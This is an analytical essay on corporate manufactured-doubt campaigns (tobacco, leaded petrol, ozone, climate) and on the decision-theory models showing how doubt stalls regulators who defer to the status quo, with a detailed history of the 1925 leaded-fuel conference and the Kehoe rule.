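# Manufactured doubt as a way to stall decisions: tobacco, leaded fuel, ozone and climate, and what they imply for cautious automated systems

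## What a manufactured-doubt campaign is

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that someone deliberately creates or amplifies because they gain if a decision comes late. Usually a company or trade association does this to delay a regulation or court case, and the uncertainty is about whether a product harms people. The best-known statement of the idea is in a nine-page proposal written in 1969 by staff at Brown & Williamson, then one of the large American cigarette makers, for advertisements that would carry text defending smoking. "Doubt is our product," they wrote, because it was the best competitor to the "body of fact" about smoking and disease already in the public's mind and would also establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of lobbying and public relations, lists Robert Pittman, a marketing supervisor, as the likely main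 author. That is an educated guess based on a neighbouring memo in which an executive vice-president ordered the work. Some retellings mistakenly credit the line to a rival company, R. J. Reynolds, but the proposal is in Brown & Williamson's own records. The plan led to real advertisements for the company's KOOL brand, which it tested on focus groups.

### Doubt, lies and honest dispute

A companion paper in the same file set a more ambitious goal, to remove from millions of minds the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer, which amounts to denying the harm outright. Denial is risky because a false claim can be used in court against whoever made it. Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobbying body, described a safer course in a memo to the Institute's president on 1 May 1972. In the passage that SourceWatch reproduces, Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty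 years the industry had followed a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", while presenting research as the only way to settle the question. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, Panzer was arguing for new methods that would keep the controversy alive.

Lying involves a false statement of fact, but a doubt campaign may contain none. *The disinformation playbook* (Reed, Hendlin and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that in 1972 Johnson & Johnson deleted the measured amount of tremolite, a form of asbestos, from a test of its baby powder that went to the US Food and Drug Administration. Such a deletion is falsification, and the original test result exposes it. A doubt campaign may instead use statements such as "the mechanism is not fully understood" and "further research would help", which are true of a great many findings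 in medicine.

In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) define manufactured doubt as knowingly changing or distorting established facts and evidence to serve an agenda, often a financial one. They believe this is the first formal definition. The definition used here emphasizes delay rather than misrepresentation, because a company can stall a regulator just as well with carefully chosen genuine findings as with invented ones.

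Manufactured doubt is hard to tell from honest dispute because scientists routinely attack each other's methods, ask for replications and publish error bars. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* notes that scientists accept some uncertainty in any evaluation, while laypeople may take it as a sign that the experts lack competence. Reed and colleagues argue that industry exploits this difference by relabelling routine scrutiny as "doubt", so that a debate about the science can replace one about the policy. Gilbert (2009), a toxicologist reviewing David Michaels's book *Doubt Is Their Product*, similarly complains that businesses press for every last bit of uncertainty to be investigated before anyone may decide anything.

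Manufactured doubt differs from honest criticism mostly in its motive and stopping point. An honest critic can say what evidence would settle the matter and does not profit from its staying open. But outsiders rarely see motive directly. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that they often had to infer intent, and that their five case studies would have been very hard to build without the internal papers that lawsuits made public. They also distinguish people who manufacture doubt from those who pass it on, such as a journalist who repeats a talking point in good faith. The manufacturer can also be a government body. They cite the US Department of Defense, whose missile and rocket fuel put perchlorate into drinking water, as one with an interest in playing down the danger.

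Manufactured doubt was practiced before the term existed. *Silicosis history*, an account of the lung disease that miners and stonecutters get from silica dust, traces the practice to a 1930 conference in Johannesburg, where physicians with industry ties helped narrow the definition of the illness for which workers could claim compensation.

### Four cases

Cigarettes cause lung cancer, heart disease and chronic bronchitis. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of healthy people, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that English-language researchers seldom cited them until much later. The evidence is therefore usually dated from 1950, when larger studies of the same design appeared in Britain and the United States. In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General, drawing on more than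 7,000 articles, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, according to CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health*. On 27 July 1965 President Johnson signed the law requiring a warning on every packet, and the ban on television advertising took effect in 1971, as PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans* reports. The label law came fifteen years after the 1950 studies, and the first real restriction on how companies could sell cigarettes came after twenty-one.

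Leaded fuel is petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines knocking. It went on sale to American motorists in 1923. Lead from the exhaust ended up in air, soil and children's blood, where it harms the developing brain. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. For the general public, a reasonable date for the first strong evidence is 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried roughly a hundred times the natural amount of lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phased reduction in 1973, and manufacturers fought the order in court until 1976. The rule came forty-nine years after the factory deaths but eight years after Patterson's paper, so the choice of start date matters more here than in any of the other cases.

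Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light, and more ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the mechanism in 1974. The United States banned most CFC spray cans four years later, in 1978. The first binding international limit, the Montreal Protocol, followed in 1987, thirteen years after the mechanism was published and two years after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

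Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and warms the planet. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by Jule Charney estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Governments first agreed to binding limits on emissions eighteen years later, in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. The limits took effect in 2008 and applied only to industrialised countries that had ratified the protocol, which the United States never did.

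These intervals show how much time the campaigns had to work in, but not how much delay they caused. Some of the delay would have happened anyway because substitutes cost money, legislatures are slow, and part of the early uncertainty was real.

### The vocabulary of a stalled decision

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to restrict a fuel additive. If the officials do nothing, the additive stays on sale. This status quo, or default, is also a choice, and people breathe the exhaust in the meantime.

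The officials' credence is the probability they give to the claim that the additive harms children, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Their standard of proof is how probable the harm must be before they will act. If their standard is 0.95 and their credence is 0.8, the additive stays on sale. The manufacturer can therefore keep selling it without persuading anyone that it is safe, either by keeping the officials' credence below their standard or by getting them to raise the standard. *Corporate practices and health* gives the reasoning behind the tactic, which is that if the evidence is ambiguous and there is no consensus, there is no need to regulate.

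Ambiguity has a narrower meaning in decision theory, where a bet is ambiguous if the probability of winning is unknown. Suppose one jar holds fifty red and fifty black balls, and another holds a hundred red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first jar whichever colour they are asked to back, and this preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. The agency's officials can face a similar kind of ambiguity. After a run of conflicting studies, they may no longer put the probability at 0.8, and may have only a sense that it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.9.

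Ambiguity aversion can push officials for or against a rule, depending on where they see the uncertainty. If the rule's cost is given as a firm dollar figure and its benefit as a vague range of avoided illness, ambiguity aversion favours leaving things alone. If officials dwell on the unknown size of the harm, it can favour a ban. A campaign therefore has an interest in where officials see uncertainty, as well as in how much they see.

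These terms apply to software too. A cautious automated system abstains, falls back to a default or asks a human when its confidence is too low. For example, a bank's fraud filter might block a transfer only when it scores the chance of fraud above 0.9, and otherwise let the money go through or pass the case to a clerk. The score corresponds to credence, 0.9 is the standard of proof, and the transfer going through is the status quo. A fraudster can exploit the threshold with reassuring paperwork in much the same way that a manufacturer can with a favourable study, although how similar the two cases are would need to be measured.

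### How researchers have catalogued the tactics

*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) is the widest survey of corporate influence over science. It codes 68 books, papers and reports line by line, starting from six categories that White and Bero proposed in 2010 and adding new ones as needed. It covers eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. It sorts their conduct into 5 broad strategies, 19 middle-level ones and 64 detailed ones. The broad strategies are to skew which studies exist, skew how people interpret them, spread favourable studies, reshape the rules by which policymakers use evidence, and make the industry look trustworthy.

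All eight industries used at least four of the five. At the middle level, the tobacco companies used all 19 strategies, the chemical industry 18 and the gambling industry 10. The low figures may partly reflect limited research, since a blank in the table means only that Legg and colleagues found no evidence of a strategy, and researchers have studied gambling for a much shorter time than tobacco. Five of the 68 sources had authors with industry funding or another declared conflict of interest. Legg and colleagues analysed those five separately and found no substantive difference in the strategies they described.

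Goldberg and Vandenberg went deeper into fewer cases: tobacco, coal, sugar, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank whose physicists disputed climate science. They listed 28 tactics, five of which turned up in all five cases:

- attacking the design of unwelcome studies
- recruiting reputable people
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government

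Goldberg and Vandenberg call these five tactics the most effective, but they have shown only that the five are common, because they chose cases that were already well documented and had no failed campaigns for comparison. They also warn that honest people use some of the 28 tactics. A health advocate may exaggerate, and a scientific society may hold a one-sided conference, without meaning to mislead anyone. Several tactics together, or a more serious one such as hiding results, are stronger evidence of a manufactured-doubt campaign than a single minor tactic.

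Both catalogues sort tactics by what the company does. If we sort them instead by the part of a decision they affect, five stand out as most important to anyone who waits to be sure before acting.

One way to manufacture doubt is to demand a higher standard of proof. In the 1990s tobacco companies promoted the principle that regulators should disregard any study showing a relative risk of two or less, meaning that exposure at most doubled the chance of disease. Second-hand smoke multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 1.2 and of heart disease by about 1.3, so regulators following this principle would have disregarded the evidence against it, however good the studies were. Legg and colleagues report that the companies tried and failed to get the principle written into European Union rules.

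Showing only favourable results changes how confident people are in a claim without changing how confident they need to be before acting on it. The practice includes burying bad findings and publishing good ones repeatedly. One trial of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal appeared in six journals under different authors' names, so a reader counting papers would have counted the same patients several times.

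A manufactured-doubt campaign makes experts look divided in order to influence people who cannot judge the studies themselves and rely on whether specialists agree. A few dissenters are enough to do this. For example, the Marshall Institute presented the White House with a report that blamed the sun for global warming and left out contrary data, and cabinet members praised it.

Neither catalogue has a separate entry for asking to wait for more research, perhaps because the request is so respectable, but Panzer's memo describes it as part of the industry's strategy. The request costs the company little, and the product stays on sale until the research is finished.

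Companies can use up regulators' time by submitting more material than anyone can check. Goldberg and Vandenberg found that companies overwhelmed regulators in two of the five cases they studied. Philip Morris did the most to bring about the US Information Quality Act, which gave outside parties a formal way to challenge the science that agencies relied on. Legg and colleagues report that chemical, food and fossil fuel companies used the act in its first five years to contest minor points in many separate studies, each part of a larger body of evidence that an agency had to defend.

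## Which ways of deciding can be stalled by doubt

A doubt campaign can stall some ways of deciding far more easily than others. An example with invented costs shows why. An agency must either restrict a product or allow it. Restricting it costs 10 whether or not the product is harmful, because manufacturers must switch to a substitute. Allowing it costs 100 if the product is harmful and nothing otherwise. The example ignores anything the agency might learn by waiting.

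One way to decide is to minimise expected loss, which means multiplying each possible loss by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the lower total. If the agency assigns probability p to harm, allowing the product has an expected loss of 100p and restricting it has an expected loss of 10, so restricting is better once p passes 0.1. That threshold is the loss from restricting divided by the loss from the harm, so the stakes determine the standard of proof.

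Another agency might face the same losses but restrict nothing until its credence reaches 0.95. At a credence of 0.94 it would leave the product on sale, accepting an expected loss of 94 to avoid a loss of 10. A threshold of 0.95 would minimise expected loss only if restricting the product caused a loss of 95.

### Odds and standards of proof

Suppose both agencies start with a credence of 0.97, so both are ready to restrict. The manufacturer then produces evidence that the product is harmless. The strength this evidence needs is easiest to work out in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.97 gives odds of 0.97/0.03, or about 32.3 to 1. Contrary evidence divides these odds. For example, a finding that is twice as likely when the product is harmless as when it is harmful halves them.

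The agency that demands a probability of 0.95 needs odds of at least 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The odds start at 32.3 to 1, so contrary evidence of just over 1.7 to 1 (32.3/19) would stop it from restricting. The agency that minimises expected loss keeps restricting until the odds fall to 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, which takes contrary evidence of about 291 to 1 (32.3 × 9).

Evidence of 1.7 to 1 is weak. A small study might give a clean result 86% of the time for a harmless product and 50% of the time for a harmful one. One clean result would then favor harmlessness by 1.72 to 1, which is enough to stop the agency with the 0.95 standard. Stopping the other agency would take eleven clean results from eleven independent studies, which would happen about once in 2,000 tries for a harmful product. A manufacturer could still get eleven clean results by running twenty-odd studies and publishing only the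 clean ones.

A high standard of proof does not always make an agency this easy to stall. If the same agency starts with a credence of 0.999, stopping it takes evidence that favors the opposite conclusion by about 53 to 1. A campaign works best against officials whose evidence only just meets their standard.

An agency with a low threshold is easier to push toward restriction. If its credence in harm is 0.05, alarming evidence of slightly more than 2.1 to 1 takes it past 0.1. A company selling a substitute would gain from producing such evidence. But restricting a product when the right credence is 0.05 raises the expected loss by only 5, from 5 to 10, while allowing it when the right credence is 0.97 raises the expected loss by 87. An agency that sets its threshold by the stakes is nearly indifferent between the two options at that threshold, so a small push across it does little damage.

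### A range of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg, the decision theorist known for his work on ambiguity aversion, wrote in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of a person's information. Ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, especially when there is "conflicting opinion and evidence". A manufacturer can therefore make a question more ambiguous by adding research that conflicts with existing findings.

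Suppose the agency's models give a probability of harm between 0.90 and 0.99. The manufacturer then pays for a new model whose assumptions favor its product, and this model gives a probability of 0.05. If the officials feel unable to dismiss it, their credal set (the range of probabilities they regard as possible) now runs from 0.05 to 0.99.

Their next step depends on their decision rule. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Bewley (1986) dropped the usual assumption that a decision-maker can rank every pair of options and added the inertia rule, that people stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. In the version in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010), someone prefers an option only if its expected result is at least as good under every probability in the credal set.

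Because the product is already on sale, restricting it has to be better than allowing it at every probability in the range. Before the new model is added, restricting is better even at the lowest probability, 0.90, where the expected loss is 90 from allowing and 10 from restricting. The new model lowers the bottom of the range to 0.05, where the expected loss from allowing is only 5, so the product stays on sale. Four more studies that put the probability at 0.99 would not change this, because the bottom of the range would still be 0.05.

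New evidence can let the agency act again if officials apply it to every model in the set, including the manufacturer's. Evidence of harm with a likelihood ratio slightly above 2.1 to 1 raises a probability of harm of 0.05 to more than 0.1, and the whole range then favours restricting again. The manufacturer can respond by commissioning another model.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, started from Ellsberg's jars. They suggested that someone who knows too little about a jar to settle on one probability considers a whole set of them, and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set:

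V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here f is the option, C is the credal set and u is the person's utility, which measures how good each outcome is. The maxmin rule is to choose the option with the highest V. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which requirements a person's preferences must meet to be equivalent to following this rule. One is that mixing two options with the same sure thing never reverses the preference between them. Another is that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture is a hedge.

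An agency using the maxmin rule restricts the product both before and after the new model appears. The worst expected cost of allowing the product is 99, at the top of the range, and the worst cost of restricting it is 10. The manufacturer extended the range only at its harmless end, which doesn't change either worst cost.

The industry would do better to raise fears about restricting the product. Suppose it circulates a forecast in which every substitute fails and restriction costs 150 instead of 10. If officials using the maxmin rule cannot dismiss the forecast, they leave the product on sale, because the worst case for restricting it is now 150 and the worst case for allowing it is still 99. Alarm about the restriction can therefore stall officials who use this rule, even though doubt about the product's harm does not.

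An agency that minimises expected loss would weight each new model and average the results. A model that predicts little harm would need about 95% of the weight to keep the product on sale, and a forecast that removing it would be very costly would need about 62%. Campaigns can influence the weights too, but getting a model most of the weight is much harder than keeping it from being dismissed.

Ellsberg proposed a compromise. Each option's score is ρ times its expected result on the best estimate of the probabilities, plus (1 − ρ) times its worst expected result, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the officials' best estimates are still a 0.97 probability of harm and a cost of 10 for restricting, but they cannot rule out a cost of 150. Allowing then costs 99 − 2ρ and restricting costs 150 − 140ρ, so they restrict as long as ρ is above about 0.37.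 A campaign can therefore prevent the restriction without changing any best estimate if it makes officials distrust those estimates enough.

Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rational choice, which helps explain how the inertia and maxmin rules differ. A choice is "objectively rational" if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively rational" if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. Unanimity across the credal set corresponds to the first idea and maxmin to the second. If an agency will act only on what it can prove to everyone, anyone who can get one contrary model into the set can block it from acting.

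Gilboa and colleagues also acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge options by their worst case alone, and they discuss making the final choice with only some of the probabilities the evidence allows. Neither rule determines which models belong in the set. Ellsberg's decision-maker first rules out the distributions that seem unreasonable, and much of the fighting over product regulation is about this step.

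### The default

So far we have assumed that the product is already on sale. If it is not yet on sale and the question is whether to allow it, the inertia rule gives different answers from the same evidence and costs.

| Starting point | Probability of harm | Cost of restricting | Inertia rule | Maxmin rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | 0.90–0.99 | 10 | Restrict | Restrict |
| On sale | 0.05–0.99 | 10 | Keep on sale | Restrict |
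| On sale | 0.05–0.99 | 10–150 | Keep on sale | Keep on sale |
| Off the market | 0.05–0.99 | 10 | Keep off | Keep off |
| Off the market | 0.05–0.99 | 10–150 | Keep off | Allow |

Under the inertia rule, doubt protects whichever option is already in place. An agency that follows the maxmin rule makes the same choice whichever option it starts with, because that rule gives the status quo no special weight. The same is true of an agency that minimises expected loss.

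A fixed standard of proof works like the inertia rule. Suppose the agency allows a new product only when it is at least 95% sure the product is safe, and it is now 97% sure. New evidence will block the sale if it is just over 1.7 times as likely to appear when the product is harmful as when it is safe. Companies therefore have opposite interests at different times. While regulators keep a medicine off the market until trials are complete, its maker needs to remove doubt. Once the medicine is on sale and regulators are deciding whether to withdraw it, doubt helps the maker.

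People also lean towards the status quo without following any formal rule. *Status quo bias in decision making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports experiments in which people chose an option disproportionately often when it was the existing one, and a substantial bias in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. Ellsberg thought ambiguity aversion would often have the same effect, because people tend to know the risks of a familiar activity in some detail, or think they do, but have little evidence on the questions a new policy raises. He added that this confidence in the familiar could be self-deceptive, and that his own rule might favour current practice "even perhaps at high risk".

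Ellsberg's point explains why a campaign might describe the existing state of affairs as normal and a rule as an experiment.

*Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) argues that the consequences of continuing to emit greenhouse gases belong in the same comparison as the costs of cutting emissions, since doing nothing is also a choice. The precautionary principle goes further and reverses the burden of proof, so that an activity should stop unless someone can show that it is harmless. Critics object that precautions carry their own risks. Cutting emissions might mean building more nuclear power stations, for instance, and the principle does not settle which risk to avoid. Critics also complain that, on an extreme reading, any possibility of harm, however small, would justify a ban. Reversing the burden of proof therefore means that alarm can block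 a useful product as easily as doubt once protected a harmful one.

Deferring to the status quo also prevents a society from learning the merits of innovations it never tries, as Manski notes in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*. He examines adaptive diversification, in which a planner gives different treatments to different parts of the population and adjusts the shares as results come in. An agency might restrict the product in a few regions and find out whether the cost is nearer 10 or 150. This lets the officials answer a frightening forecast without having to refute it beforehand.

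### When uncertainty is a reason to act

In the example, harm either happens or does not, but many harms come in degrees. For those harms, wider uncertainty can strengthen the case for acting, even if the agency is not averse to ambiguity.

If damage grows as the square of warming, a certain 3 degrees of warming causes damage of 9. An even chance of 1 degree or 5 also averages 3 degrees, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2, which is 13. The extra 4 is the variance, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance. If preventing the warming cost 10 in the same units, an agency that minimised expected loss would act to prevent the uncertain warming but not the certain 3 degrees.

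The same holds for any convex damage curve, meaning one that gets steeper as warming increases (the general result is called Jensen's inequality). With a curve that the economist William Nordhaus has favoured, −0.0045T + 0.0035T², replacing a guaranteed 3 degrees of warming with an even chance of 1 or 5 raises expected damage by 78%, compared with 44% for the simple square.

Lewandowsky and colleagues make this argument for the climate with a simulation. They drew 10,000 values of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from a distribution with an average of 3°C and a long upper tail, and squared each value to get the damage. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C increased the average damage by 60%, from 9.27 to 14.83, and raised the chance of more than 5°C of warming from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of less than 2°C also rose, to 42.5%, because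 the average was fixed and most values had to fall as the tail grew. Someone opposed to regulation could therefore say truthfully that mild warming had become much more likely, even though expected damage had also risen.

Sea defences show a similar effect without any assumption about the damage curve. Suppose engineers expect the sea to rise by half a metre. If they were certain, raising the dikes by half a metre would keep the risk of flooding constant. If their estimate had a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, which Lewandowsky and colleagues give as a current estimate of the uncertainty, they would have to raise the dikes by about a metre for the same result.

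This argument assumes that doubt leaves the average unchanged. If doubt replaces a certain 3 degrees with an even chance of 0 or 4, the average drops to 2 and expected damage falls from 9 to 8. Lewandowsky and colleagues themselves observe that political appeals to uncertainty tend to dwell on the possibility that the problem is less serious than scientists expect. Doubt of that kind both widens the range and lowers the average, so whether expected damage rises or falls depends on which change has the larger effect.

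Lewandowsky and colleagues tested one such case using the judgements of real climate experts, one of whom had given a very low and very confident estimate of climate sensitivity. Replacing some of the others' estimates with copies of this one usually increased the likelihood that the risk of excessive warming was intolerably high. But that likelihood depends on the upper tail of a curve describing the spread of the experts' opinions. The average risk across the experts would still fall as more of them gave very low estimates, and an agency that minimises expected loss would act on the average.

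Another objection comes from discounting, the practice of counting future costs at less than their full value. At 1% a year, a million dollars of damage in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today, and at 5% it is worth less than 50 cents. Lewandowsky and colleagues reply that higher climate sensitivity also makes warming faster, so the larger damages arrive no later than the smaller ones and remain larger at any discount rate. This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty weakens the case for cutting emissions. It does not show that the cuts are worth their price, since a high enough discount rate can shrink even the larger damages below the cost of preventing them.

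Uncertainty also affects the remedy. In a companion paper, Lewandowsky and colleagues ran simulations in which wider uncertainty made emission cuts less likely to keep warming within a target such as 2°C. An agency might respond with deeper cuts, while an opponent might argue that the cuts are futile.

### Are officials ambiguity averse?

Officials may not follow any of these rules, and few researchers have directly tested whether they do. Berger and Bosetti, in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, ran a small experiment at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. Their 80 participants came from 49 countries, and 43 of them were climate negotiators. Most of the others represented campaign groups or worked in research. Each participant could win €50 by betting on the colour of a ball, though only one in fifty would play for real money.

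Berger and Bosetti compared an urn holding 50 red and 50 black balls with three alternatives. When the alternative held 100 balls in unknown proportions, 57.5% of participants preferred the known urn, 27.5% were indifferent and 15% preferred the unknown one. Another alternative held only red balls or only black ones, depending on a coin toss. About half of participants were indifferent between that urn and the known one, as the probabilities imply they should be.

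The remaining urn comes closest to a doubt campaign. Participants heard from two experts with excellent track records, one of whom said that all the balls were red and the other that they were all black. If participants had given the experts equal weight, they would have valued this urn exactly as much as the known urn, but 51% preferred the known urn and only 29% were indifferent. Of the 41 people who avoided the urn the experts disagreed about, 34 also avoided the urn with unknown proportions. Many participants evidently treated disagreement between experts as a kind of ambiguity and preferred not to bet on it.

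Berger and Bosetti also tested 189 university students, who were more often averse to ambiguity (70.4%) and to the disputed urn (62.4%) than the policymakers were. The policymakers' result is therefore not peculiar to the conference, and professionals are not unusually timid.

The experiment does not show that officials leave harmful products on sale. Its participants had no status quo to protect, and betting on a ball is very different from setting a regulation, as Berger and Bosetti acknowledge. They also cite climate policy models in which ambiguity aversion leads to stricter emissions limits, because the damage is what is ambiguous.

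### Ambiguity on purpose

Economists have studied whether a persuader can gain by being deliberately ambiguous. In the standard model of persuasion, a sender designs a test, announces its error rates and commits to reporting the result. The receiver then updates their beliefs and chooses. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) gives an example in which a politician wants a voter to choose the status quo over a new policy. The new policy is equally likely to turn out well or badly, and a voter who learns nothing chooses it.

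With an ordinary test, the politician can get the status quo at most three-quarters of the time. One quarter of the time, the test proves that the policy will work, and the voter adopts it. The rest of the time, the result leaves the voter two-thirds sure that the policy will fail, which is just enough for them to reject it.

An ambiguous test does better. The politician promises a test that reveals the truth perfectly, but nobody knows which result means the policy will work. A blue result may mean that it will work or that it will fail, so the voter's credence goes from 0.5 to anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the maxmin rule the voter assumes the worst and keeps the status quo, and would do the same after a green result. The politician therefore always wins, even though the voter learns nothing from the test. The economists Beauchêne, Li and Li first worked out this advantage in 2019.

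Cheng shows that it depends on the voter abandoning a plan. Before the test, the voter could see that neither colour would be useful, and would have planned to adopt the policy whatever the result. A voter who sticks to that plan, whom economists call dynamically consistent, is immune. Cheng proves that when both sides use the maxmin rule and the receiver is dynamically consistent, a sender gains nothing from ambiguity beyond what an ordinary test would achieve. An agency could do the equivalent by deciding before a study begins which results would change its mind.

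*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to people who dislike ambiguity less than the maxmin rule implies. A sender still never benefits from ambiguous messages when a dynamically consistent receiver has only two options, such as allowing and restricting, but can sometimes benefit when the receiver has three or more.

In their example, a bank regulator designs a stress test for an investor with three possible investments, one of which is speculative and bad for the economy. The best ordinary test is equivalent to a mixture that reveals everything three-quarters of the time and nothing one quarter of the time. The regulator earns 1.5 when the test reveals everything and 0.5 when it reveals nothing, for an average of 1.25, and the investor earns the same. If the mixture is ambiguous, an investor who dislikes ambiguity acts as though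 the uninformative test were more likely than it is. The regulator can then use the informative test more than three-quarters of the time without leading the investor to speculate, and both end up better off.

In this kind of ambiguous persuasion, the sender gains from a test that is better for both sides, whereas a manufacturer of a harmful product such as tobacco gains at the public's expense. Regulators usually have a third option, such as a warning label, so the result about two options does not protect them completely.

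The models also assume that the sender is open about the ambiguity. The receiver knows which tests are possible. If the sender chose among them, the receiver would guess the choice from the sender's interests, so both papers suggest leaving the selection to a third party or to a draw from an urn like Ellsberg's. A company that commissions its own studies and hides its role breaks the assumption of openness. Officials who knew of its role could discount the studies, and much of a real campaign's power comes from their not knowing.

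There is some laboratory evidence that people respond to vague messages. In *Reacting to ambiguous messages* (2022), Kellner, Le Quement and Riener report that deliberately ambiguous language had a significant effect even on participants who were good at updating probabilities. Among those who were also ambiguity averse, a significant part of the effect came from a desire to reduce the ambiguity.

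## Raising the standard of proof: leaded fuel

A manufacturer can gain by persuading officials that only near-certain harm justifies a restriction. The makers of leaded petrol did this in 1925, when nobody had good evidence about the public's exposure, and their standard lasted for half a century in the United States.

### The factory deaths and the conference

General Motors discovered in 1921 that tetraethyl lead stopped engines knocking. With DuPont and Standard Oil it set up the Ethyl Corporation, which kept the word "lead" out of its name and sales literature, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 Hugh Cumming, the US Surgeon General, asked whether the companies had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind the discovery, replied that they had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been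 taken". He was still confident the average street would be almost free of lead.

In October 1924 a worker at Standard Oil's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, began hallucinating and died within days. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports that the three American plants had between 13 and 15 known deaths and that more than 300 men became psychotic. New York banned leaded fuel, and in May 1925 the makers suspended sales themselves.

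Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. Everyone there agreed that the factory deaths had to stop, and Ethyl promised to prevent more. They disagreed about the risk to the public, who would breathe much smaller amounts of lead for much longer. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the government noticed. Touart, a New York physician who had treated some of the workers, wanted the fuel kept off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

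Robert Kehoe, a young physician General Motors had hired to investigate the plants, said on the industry's behalf that the companies would stop selling the fuel at once if anyone could show that "an actual hazard exists" from handling it or breathing its exhaust. But he said they would not give up such a valuable product "on the basis of opinion". Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only "proofs of the fact" could justify stopping it.

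The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, paid entirely from public funds. They had about seven months and studied 252 men, including garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. In January 1926 they reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided regulations controlled how the fuel was distributed and used. They also warned that wider use might create a greater hazard, that even the slight storage of lead they had observed might eventually cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

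The Public Health Service never continued its investigation of leaded fuel. Kehoe advised that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, further studies should be done "at the expense of the industry most concerned", and the service agreed. Leaded petrol went back on sale in June 1926.

### Why the companies could not lose

The companies had little to fear from Kehoe's offer that they would give up their product if the evidence went against them, although it sounds fair. Nriagu (1998) explains why in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, drawing on Alan Loeb, who wrote two histories of the episode and named the offer the Kehoe rule.

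Kehoe did not define a hazard or say how much proof would be enough and who would judge it, and nobody could enforce the promise in court. Loeb observed that Ethyl would do well either way, because selling the fuel had been the right decision if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, proving so would take many years while the public bore the harm.

The industry also controlled the research that might have produced the proof. Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont gave $130,000 to start the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with Kehoe in charge, and industry paid all but one dollar a year of his salary. For the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded every study of the additive. Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was "the only source of new information" on health standards for lead. This arrangement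 could work without anyone falsifying results, because questions that the laboratory's researchers did not study usually went unanswered.

When the laboratory did study people's exposure, Kehoe could interpret the results as reassuring. He compared workers who handled the additive with men at the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. Critics at the conference had objected that the comparison group was breathing the same fumes. Kehoe then tested people in a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation. But his own measurements showed lead in the pottery the villagers used for cooking and eating.

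His definition of poisoning also made harm harder to find. He counted only recognisable clinical illness, and reported no poisoning in young children with less than 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood. A child who had lost some intelligence but had no convulsions or colic would not count as a case.

The industry treated the benefits of leaded fuel as certain and the harms as conjecture. It could demonstrate the fuel savings in 1925, but the slow poisoning Henderson warned of would take decades to appear. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales would already have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to Ethyl.

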